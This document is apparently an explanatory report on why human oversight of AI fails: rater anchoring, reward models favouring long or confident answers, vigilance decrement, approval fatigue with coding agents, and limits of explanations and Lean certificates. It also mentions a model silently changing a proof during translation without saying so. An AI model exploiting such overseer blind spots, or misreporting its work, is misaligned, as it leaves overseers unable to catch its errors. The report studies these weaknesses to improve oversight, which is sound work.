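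One precaution is to show people the model's label only after they have committed to a first judgment, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did in a project on inferring facts about speakers from text. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which tests whether models can find the step at which an AI agent went wrong, instead reported how often the final human labels matched each model's suggestion. A high match rate could mean that the model's suggestions were accurate or that people followed them. To tell which, a developer needs people to label some items without seeing the suggestion, as *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends.

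### Confident tone, length and layout

The style of an answer can affect its rating even when raters see no suggestion. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and hid those instructions from the people rating the answers. The researchers then checked a sample for errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in all kinds of answers, but they missed more when the tone was assertive. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer in the cautious answers, partly because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

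General impressions also affected specific ratings. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired an answer with the wrong question. Crowdworkers rightly marked the answer as irrelevant, but they also rated it less factual, even though the instructions asked whether its statements were true regardless of the question. When other crowdworkers gave each answer a single quality score, a factual error lowered the score much less than a refusal to answer. A developer who collects only overall preferences will therefore learn little about accuracy.

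The models in that experiment are now very old, and current ones make fewer of the obvious mistakes that crowdworkers might have caught. But the problem it exposed applies to stronger models too, because a rater who can't check a claim has little except its presentation to judge it by. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), people judged annotations by an AI and by humans to be about equally accurate but were more likely to prefer the AI's, citing their consistency, clarity and formatting. Fewer than half chose the AI outright, and their stated reasons may not be their real ones.

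AI raters have this problem too. Mackenzie (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that models judging search results gave inflated scores to passages that did not answer the query, and that a passage's length and surface wording could affect the scores.

Position on the page is easier to correct for. Beck and colleagues cite earlier studies in which item order and screen layout affected annotators' work. If raters slightly favour the answer on the left, a developer can put each model's answers there half the time, and the advantage roughly cancels out. This doesn't work for length or tone, because they are part of the answer itself.

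### Why a shared error survives averaging

Averaging ratings reduces random errors but not a bias that all raters share. Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 7, and each score is typically off by one point in a random direction. The average of four ratings is typically off by half a point, and the average of 100 by a tenth of a point. If a confident tone also adds half a point to every score, the average of 100 ratings is still about half a point too high.

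Majority voting has the same weakness. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) cites a theoretical result that the error rate falls exponentially as more people label each item, and other work that recommends voting when annotators are reasonably reliable. Five independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 94% of the time. But if all five see the same wrong suggestion and each has a 60% chance of accepting it, the majority will be wrong about 68% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem implies that adding annotators would raise that error rate.

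Developers often use agreement between annotators as a sign of quality, but they can't detect this problem that way. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement may overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestions. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) adds that errors can distort later analyses even when accuracy and agreement are both high. Adding a second model as a check may not help much. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that models agreed with one another more than with human labels, which suggests that they share some errors.

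A reward model turns a shared preference into a general rule. Random mistakes have no consistent connection with any feature of an answer, so there is nothing in them for the reward model to learn. A preference for length appears in comparisons on every subject, and giving longer answers higher numbers helps to predict what raters will choose. Suppose that, between two equally good answers, raters choose one that is twice as long 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model this is worth ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41, in reward. Suppose also that they choose a correct answer over a wrong one of the same length 65% of the time, which is worth about 0.62. If the two effects add up, a wrong answer that is four times as long as the correct one gains 0.82 for its length and comes out ahead:

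correct answer's lead = 0.62 − (2 × 0.41) = −0.20

A rater who makes this mistake once distorts one comparison, but the reward model can repeat it in every answer it scores, including answers on subjects no rater saw. The model in training can then raise its reward by writing more. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary signs of something similar with tone. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model whose answers raters considered equally good, although the two models also differed in other ways.

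Developers can try to subtract the effect of style. They add terms for differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula, estimate how much each affects people's choices, and rank the models with those effects removed. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, introduced a style-controlled leaderboard in 2024. The correction can remove too much, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it explains more. It also works only for cues that developers measure. Length is easy to measure, but a developer can't tell whether an answer sounds overconfident without knowing whether it is right.

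## Can people keep catching errors that have become rare?

Anchors and style affect how a rater judges a single answer. But a rater usually judges many answers in a row, and a better model gives fewer bad ones. The overseer of a good model therefore has to watch for rare errors, as the wartime radar operators had to watch for rare signals.

### Watching for a signal that seldom comes

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why trained British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, describe his laboratory version of the job, reported in 1948. For two hours, people watched a pointer move round a blank background in regular steps, like a clock hand, and had to notice its occasional double jumps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on how well tank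 crews keep watch, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and declined more slowly after that. In later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss came in the first 15 minutes.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that Mackworth reduced or removed the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive did not help, and neither did the word "Verify" for the students in Skitka's flight simulator.

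Psychologists still disagree about the cause. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* divides the explanations into overload and underload theories. On the overload view, keeping watch takes effort and uses up a limited supply of mental resources. On the underload view, the task is so monotonous that attention drifts. People do find the work hard. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites one experiment in which watching for brighter lights raised stress hormones, as did a hectic task with levers and pedals, and another in which reported fatigue more than doubled in 40 minutes. These findings don't rule out underload, because forcing oneself to attend to something dull is also tiring. The benefits of a break don't rule it out either, because a break could restore resources or relieve monotony.

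Giving people more to do has had mixed results, though it should help if underload alone caused the decline. People who monitored three displays at once got worse from the first signal onwards. In other experiments, the performance of people who monitored between six and 36 sources for several hours declined little or not at all, though they missed many signals throughout.

An answer stays on a rater's screen until the rater moves on, unlike Mackworth's double jump, which lasted only a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that radiologists and airport screeners also examine images that stay in view, so experiments with brief signals may not describe their work well. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues therefore studied searches in which people can look for as long as they like but seldom find anything.

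### Rare targets in plain view

In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images of baggage missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did (figures from *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Others have since found it in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and simple letters, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Both groups look for targets that are present in much less than 1% of cases. For example, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America are likely to have it.

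When people expect to find nothing, they look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that it is clear, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests they are more reluctant to report a target, not just worse at seeing one. Another explanation is mind wandering, which Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) concluded is the main reason people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays.

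Signal detection theory explains why even an overseer who never lost concentration would have trouble catching rare errors.

### Why a careful overseer still misses rare errors

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they report one of them. Suppose each output from a model makes the overseer suspicious to some degree, which we can write as a number. Suspicion averages 0 for good outputs and a higher number, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), for bad ones, and for each kind it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The overseer's sensitivity is d′, the distance between the two averages. The overseer flags any output that raises their suspicion above a threshold, called the response criterion.

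If d′ is 2 and the threshold is 1, halfway between the averages, the overseer catches 84% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 16% of good ones. If half the outputs are bad, no other threshold would give more correct verdicts.

Now suppose the model improves until only 100 of every 10,000 outputs are bad, and the overseer keeps the same threshold. The overseer flags 84 bad outputs and about 1,570 good ones, so only about 5% of the flags are correct. Overall accuracy is still 84%, but someone who approved every output without reading it would be 99% accurate.

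An overseer who wants as many correct verdicts as possible has to demand stronger grounds for suspicion. The best threshold is

threshold = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln(good outputs / bad outputs)

which here is 1 + ½ × ln(99), or about 3.3. An output with a suspicion of 3 is well above the average for bad outputs, yet it has only a 36% chance of being bad, because good outputs are so much more common. With the threshold at 3.3, the overseer catches about 10 of the 100 bad outputs and wrongly flags about five good ones. Accuracy is 99.05%, barely better than passing everything. This overseer is neither tired nor careless, and still has a false-pass rate of 90%.

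Accuracy treats a missed error and a false flag as equally bad. If a miss is worse, the threshold should be lower, and the formula becomes

threshold = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(good / bad) × (cost of a false flag / cost of a miss)]

For the same 10,000 outputs, this gives:

| Cost of a miss, in false flags | Best threshold | Bad outputs caught (of 100) | Good outputs flagged (of 9,900) | Share of flags that are correct |
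|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 44 | 158 | 22% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 84 | 1,583 | 5% |

A developer can therefore have most of the errors caught, but someone must then deal with about 19 false flags for every real error. The overseer also has to keep flagging outputs that nearly always turn out to be fine, which lowers their accuracy score. Greater sensitivity would help with fewer false flags. With d′ at 3, and misses and false flags counted as equally bad, the best threshold catches about 49 of the 100 bad outputs and wrongly flags about 12 good ones.

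The theory also distinguishes reasons why people might catch fewer signals during a long watch: their threshold rises, their sensitivity falls, or both. *The vigilance decrement* traces a long dispute over these explanations. In a 1977 review, John Swets, one of the theory's developers, found that people's thresholds consistently rose over time and that this often explained the whole decline. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell in the large majority of them. But people in these experiments often raised so few false alarms that researchers could not estimate sensitivity well. A person who stops looking for a few minutes also produces no hits or false alarms, which can look in the statistics like a higher threshold combined with lower sensitivity. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, recent work that separates such lapses from changes in threshold and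 sensitivity has found more consistent evidence for lapses and higher thresholds than for lower sensitivity.

Rest helps raters whose attention has lapsed, but it may not help those who have learned that the model is nearly always right and now need stronger evidence before they flag an error.

### Approving what a coding agent does

Coding agents are AI models that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask permission before they act, so users review a long series of mostly harmless requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

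Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for larger pieces of work. A user who read every request might still approve nearly all of them if nearly all were safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Rejecting a plan may also mean only that the user wanted something different. Other figures suggest more strongly that people don't want to review each command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and nearly half of the users who work from the command line have written rules that approve some commands in advance.

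To find out whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers. At one point in each session, the firm replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but people who approve quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests, and Anthropic does not report whether the firm allowed for this. About 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure.

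An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including all but six of those that people refused. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, so human review would have added about half a percentage point to the share blocked. The automated check's block rate also stayed the same however long the session was.

Anthropic ran this comparison to support a product decision. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and they might have been more careful if they had been. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the automated check blocked in the experiment, and the table above shows how easily a reviewer can catch more errors by flagging more items overall. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

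Reviewers of finished code face larger and less frequent decisions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are merged. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was producing 3.1 times as many as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

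| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers may have had a fixed amount of attention to spread over more work, or more of the code may have been good enough to need no comment.

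The outcome measures don't show which it was. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, and engineers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say that these measures could miss defects and code that is hard to maintain. Engineers can reverse a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and a smaller share of changes now had any human review. Reviewers did not neglect AI-written code in particular. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, and adjusting for size, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval or rejection.

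The company had an unlimited budget for AI tools and a public target, so its figures may not be typical. But developers elsewhere, surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), also said that AI had increased the burden of review through the number, size and quality of pull requests, which can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Some firms have responded more radically, such as the software company StrongDM, where agents work under the rule that humans must not review code.

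Unlike all of these reviewers, training raters will probably never see the consequences of a bad verdict. Raters paid for each comparison have an incentive to hurry. Developers have a similar one, because approving everything gets them finished work sooner, at least until something breaks.

### Which remedies need a known answer?

Breaks don't require anyone to know which outputs are bad. Mackworth's half-hour break worked, and *The vigilance decrement* cites a 1958 experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. A rating platform could easily do the same. But breaks address lapses during a long session, and the testers who approved a dangerous command did so soon after starting.

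Most attempts to make people search more thoroughly have failed. Forcing searchers to wait before answering did not remove the prevalence effect, nor did using an eye tracker to show them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Experiments with a second searcher have given mixed results. Letting people correct an answer they had just given reduced misses, but *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* notes that it made little difference on hard tasks. Corrections help mainly when someone has pressed the usual button out of habit and realises it at once, so the chance to make them would not help a rater who doesn't understand the zebrafish question.

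Becker and colleagues describe a change of instructions that removed the effect completely. Searchers were asked to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of deciding whether a target was present. The effect came back when other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target.

The pairwise comparisons used in RLHF resemble the first version, since the rater must prefer one answer even when both seem good. With d′ at 2, a rater who compares a bad answer with a good one will prefer the good one about 92% of the time, no matter how rare bad answers are. This is an advantage for training. But the rater's choice doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable, and someone who has to approve a command or release a model needs to know that.

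Developers can also make errors less rare in the material people see. Suppose an automated filter with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 1 screens the 10,000 outputs first. It flags about 1,655 for a person to review, of which 5% are bad. If the person's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, a person using the threshold that maximises accuracy on this smaller set catches about 27 of the original 100 bad outputs, compared with 10 for a person who reads everything. However, nobody sees the 16 bad outputs that the filter misses. This arrangement resembles AISI's plan for auditing models that may be scheming. To find out how much the filter misses, a developer would need a sample of outputs whose faults are already known.

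*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the prevalence effect. This fits the theory, because someone rewarded for each target found loses a reward by missing one. But paying raters for the errors they catch requires someone to know the right verdict, as does giving them feedback on real cases, so a developer can't use either method for errors that nobody can identify.

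Airport scanners in many countries project a fictitious gun or bomb into the image of a real bag, and screeners who spot it are told at once that it was fake. To plant errors among a model's outputs in the same way, a developer needs only some outputs known to be wrong, which an expert could make by altering verified answers. Adding 1,000 of them to the 10,000 outputs would raise the share of bad ones from 1% to 10%. The accuracy-maximising threshold would then fall from 3.3 to 2.1, and a reviewer using it would catch about 46% of the real errors, if those were as easy to spot as the planted ones.

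Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped people find rare targets. It also increased false alarms, as expected when people lower their threshold for reporting a target. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among L-shapes, with a T in 10% of displays. The students found more Ts, with no rise in false alarms, when the researchers inserted 50 extra trials with feedback, either in one block or scattered among the 250 ordinary trials. A later experiment suggested that the scattered trials worked mainly by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback alone.

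Planting test cases may not improve on what inspectors already do. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that screening with planted cases detected no more cancers than having two people read each scan. The more serious limitation appeared when Becker and colleagues had people look for two targets, T and O, and varied how often each appeared in the extra trials. The more often people had practised on a target, the more they improved at finding it. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at items resembling the targets they had seen most often, and did not inspect more of each display.

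A developer who plants swapped digits will therefore get raters who are good at finding swapped digits, and Beck and colleagues found that people already catch those fairly well. Raters' catch rate on planted errors also gives a misleading estimate of their false-pass rate if the model's real errors are of another kind. Airport authorities know roughly what a gun looks like on a scanner. To plant realistic errors in the work of a model that is better than any expert, someone would have to know what the model's mistakes look like, and training may have favoured mistakes that people don't recognise.

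## When does an explanation let a person check an answer?

Raters who don't know what a model's mistakes look like might still catch one if they could see the reasons for its answer. Researchers in explainable AI have worked for years on programs that provide these reasons. Some highlight the words or figures that most influenced an answer, and others write out an argument for it. The researchers hope people will notice when the reasons are bad and reject the answer.

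### More agreement, right or wrong

In some early experiments, people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that this happened only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the best human-AI team. In such cases, people can raise their scores just by agreeing with the AI more often.

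Suppose a model gets 75% of two-option questions right, and people accept 80% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. An explanation then raises acceptance to 90%, again for right and wrong answers alike:

Without explanation: 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 65%

With explanation: 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 70%

Accuracy rises by five points, but the false-pass rate also rises, from 80% to 90%. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanation had helped people judge the answers.

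Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as their participants, so that agreeing with it more often would not in itself make them more accurate. In studies on three datasets, participants judged the sentiment of a text or answered logic questions, and saw explanations in only some conditions. People helped by the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, a result called complementarity. Explanations did not increase this benefit, but they made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

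*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a film review that begins by praising the special effects and the theme, then complains about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI that wrongly labels the review positive can cite the opening praise as its explanation. Someone who reads only the cited lines will find the label well supported. To catch the error they have to read the whole review, and then they don't need the explanation.

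### What a drawn path proves

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. Their example is a maze, where the question is whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. If the AI answers only "yes", a person must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it to see whether it goes through a wall, and has to solve the maze only if it does.

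With explanations like this, even a poor AI can help. Fok and Weld imagine someone who can classify 80% of a set of images correctly, and an AI that is right about only 10% of them but always lets the person see whether it is right. The person accepts the AI's good answers and works out the rest:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

The opposite case, in which a person can check an answer they could not have found, matters more for scalable oversight. Someone who could never solve a large maze could still check a path drawn by a far better solver and reject it if it was wrong.

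Computer scientists have long studied problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. One is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. A network of 50 points has about 7 × 10²³ possible colourings, and no known method avoids very long searches in the worst case. But anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once. The colouring is a certificate, meaning evidence that makes it easy to verify that a solution exists. Fok and Weld compare the path through the maze to such a certificate.

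Overseers often need to know that something, such as a bug, is absent, and a certificate of this kind can't show that. A drawn path that hits a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution. Similarly, a model can prove that a program has a bug by supplying an input that crashes it, but a hundred inputs that don't crash it can't prove that the program is safe.

Fok and Weld then change the question, asking which of three exits is nearest. They predict that drawing the path to one exit will not help much, because people also need to see the shortest paths to the other two. Even three drawn paths might not be enough, since a person can measure them but can't confirm that no shorter ones exist. A rater who compares two answers has a similar problem. An explanation of answer A to the zebrafish question could describe the side effects of such reagents accurately and still leave out the healthy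 mutant fish, which only answer B explains.

To test their argument, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies, noting whether the explanation allowed verification and whether people and AI together beat both alone:

| Did the explanation allow verification? | No complementarity | Complementarity, perhaps without help from the explanation | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | 3 | 0 |
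| Yes | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The middle column includes both of Bansal's tasks, because participants did as well with only the AI's recommendation and its confidence as with an explanation. The five successes were one study each of mazes, quiz questions, and questions answered from Wikipedia, and two studies in which people questioned a model about multiple-choice problems.

The pattern may partly reflect hindsight, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the studies' results were already known. Two of the studies asked multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld list one as unverifiable and unsuccessful, and the other, where people could converse with the model, as verifiable and successful. Conversation may have made the difference, but the second study's explanations could also have looked easier to verify because they had succeeded.

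The successful experiment, run at Anthropic by Bowman and colleagues, now looks like weaker support because a reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues suggests that participants got some of the exam questions right without verifying anything.

An explanation can help a person check an answer even if it doesn't describe how the AI reached it. Fok and Weld point out that the weights of a large formula may describe an AI's reasoning exactly but be useless to someone checking one decision. If an AI solves a maze by some other method and then draws a path through it, a person can still easily follow the path to check the solution. Raters can therefore use an explanation they have no reason to trust, if they can check its claims.

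### Why people skip checks they could make

People don't always check an answer when they could. Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose 2023 maze study is one of the successes in Fok and Weld's table, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain by avoiding a mistake. In the maze experiments, over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake. An explanation helped when it made checking much easier than solving the maze.

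In its simplest form, the account implies that a person should check an answer when

chance the answer is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of accepting a wrong answer > cost of checking

A rater's time might be worth £15 an hour, and they might lose £1 for each wrong answer they accept. If a quarter of the answers are wrong and a check reveals every error, each check is worth 25p, or one minute of the rater's time. If only 1% are wrong, it is worth 1p, or 2.4 seconds. An explanation that is quick enough to be worth checking for one model may therefore take too long to check for a more accurate one. People who rate answers to train a model may have even less reason to check, because they usually lose nothing by giving a wrong verdict, even though it may cost the developer a great deal.

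A developer can push people to think before they accept an AI's answer, instead of making the answer easier to check. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such "cognitive forcing" designs in 2021. People had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's advice to appear, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefits went mainly to people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking hard, and they may have needed the least help.

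However, deciding first does not make up for missing knowledge. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers decided first and were still no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. Cognitive forcing can make people look for a contradiction, but it can't enable them to recognise one in a subject they don't understand.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, chose questions that a typical person could at least reason about. They gave 400 people two hard logic problems from the law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Everyone answered first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and participants could earn a bonus for good answers both before and after seeing it. One group saw the advice as GPT-4o gave it, and each of the other groups saw it with one of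 three changes:

| Change to the advice | Result |
|---|---|
| A disclaimer about relying on it | Better reliance and better-calibrated confidence, on the logic problems only |
| Highlighting of uncertain words | The smallest effect on reliance, and worse opinions of the advice |
| Hints in place of a direct answer | More willingness to stick with a good answer of one's own, but much more time |

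The changes reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which Bo and colleagues graded by whether each piece of advice was right. People accepted less bad advice largely because they accepted less advice overall. Their confidence also tended to rise more after a wrong choice between their own answer and GPT-4o's than after a right one. The study used only two questions of each kind, but the result fits Fok and Weld's argument. A disclaimer or a highlighted word can prompt someone to be careful without giving them a way to check whether the answer is right.

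### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a model can come much closer to giving an explanation that lets a person check its answer. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Someone translates a theorem and its proof into Lean, and a computer accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it. An overseer can run this check even when finding the proof would be far beyond their ability.

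On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that they form 372 families of related results. On average, each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

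The other results had to be checked without a certificate. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated one argument and a construction that two other manuscripts used. It also revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its own internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The Infobae article also reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version.

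Experts may struggle even to read those proofs. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant. A proof checker such as Lean could not have judged their relevance for him, because it can establish that a theorem is true but not that it is new or worth knowing.

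### What the computer leaves to a person

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, which can save a person a great deal of reading. The person still has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) says that the ten earlier results OpenAI released in August ran to 249 pages, with a Lean certificate for each. Someone who trusts Lean can concentrate on the theorems and the definitions they use instead of reading the proofs.

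But those few lines can contain errors that are easy to miss. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example in which a model should translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" but writes "prime" instead of "odd". The second statement is also true, so Lean will accept a proof of it without warning that it isn't the statement the author wanted.

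A less obvious example involves a definition. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest whole number that is not the sum of two whole numbers, counting zero as a whole number. There is no such n, since every number is the sum of itself and zero, so any later claim about n is meaningless. A natural Lean translation uses a function that returns the smallest member of a set, or 0 if the set is empty. Lean therefore treats n as 0 and accepts the theorems that follow. A reader has to know about this convention to see that anything is wrong.

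Having other AI models check the translation has not solved the problem. Bastounis and colleagues report that Meta claimed in spring 2026 to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified entries. Other AI models did most of the checking for faithfulness, but Lean users soon objected. For one book, Meta claimed to have translated 56% of the target statements, but the reviewer Jack McCarthy could not find one translated statement without a fatal error. All of the code had passed Lean's checks. People caught the errors because they knew both the mathematics and Lean, which few raters do.

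Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always tell whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation, because whether a definition makes sense can depend on equations that no general method can settle. This limits any program that has to handle every possible text, but it doesn't stop a specialist from checking a particular theorem, which is usually all an overseer needs to do.

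Bastounis and colleagues' main example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI announced the proof in September 2026 with both a written paper and a Lean version, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the two don't match. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, whereas the closest Lean theorem requires five and is therefore weaker. Another estimate differs in both its statement and its proof.

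One of their examples shows how such a mismatch can hide an error. They gave ChatGPT a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a false proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factorisation without saying so. Lean therefore accepted a sound proof of the theorem, even though the written proof was still wrong.

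How much this matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If the Lean theorem states the problem faithfully, a rater who only has to decide whether the result is true can accept it without reading the paper. This is an extreme case of Fok and Weld's point that an explanation need not reflect the original reasoning. A mathematician who wants to reuse an estimate from the paper can't rely on the Lean check, because the computer checked a different estimate.

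A result can also be verified without teaching anyone anything. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes proof was announced, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. Certificates could therefore give developers a reliable training signal for mathematics even if people can't follow how the model gets its results.

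### Answers without a certificate

Suppose a city asks a superhuman model whether to charge drivers for entering the centre. The model recommends a charge and supplies a 60-page analysis. The city's staff can check the arithmetic, run the code and look up the citations, but they have no comparable way to check that drivers will switch to buses, or that cleaner air is worth the cost to people who have to drive.

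Fok and Weld borrow a related distinction from psychologists who study group decisions. In an "intellective" task, such as a mathematical puzzle, someone with the right answer can demonstrate it to the others. This requires a shared system of rules, enough information to settle the question, listeners who know enough to recognise a solution, and a person with the ability, motivation and time to present it. A "judgmental" task involves values, taste or predictions about behaviour, and has no demonstrable answer. The congestion charge has elements of both.

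Better explanations can't remove all uncertainty. Fok and Weld give the example of predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, which depends partly on events that neither the person nor the AI can see. The city will eventually find out what happened to its traffic, but not what would have happened without the charge. The value of a plan for AI safety research similarly depends on which experiments turn out to be informative and on what researchers would have done instead.

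Checking the parts that can be checked still helps, though perhaps less than it seems to. Suppose the recommendation depends on 15 facts or calculations, each 95% likely to be right, and five forecasts, each 80% likely to be right. If errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is

0.95¹⁵ × 0.80⁵ ≈ 15%

If staff check all 15 facts and calculations and find no mistakes, the chance that the whole analysis is correct rises only to 0.80⁵, or about 33%. But after verifying three-quarters of the analysis, the staff may feel much more confident, just as Recchia and colleagues' freelancers took support for part of an answer as support for the whole.

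## Do AI assistants make human raters more accurate?

Raters who can't check every step of an answer could have another AI model do some of the checking. This improves the training signal only if the rater and the assisting model are more accurate together than either is alone, which researchers call complementarity. Otherwise, the developer could use the assisting model's ratings and save the rater's time.

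*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| People with AI, compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
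|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was the people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

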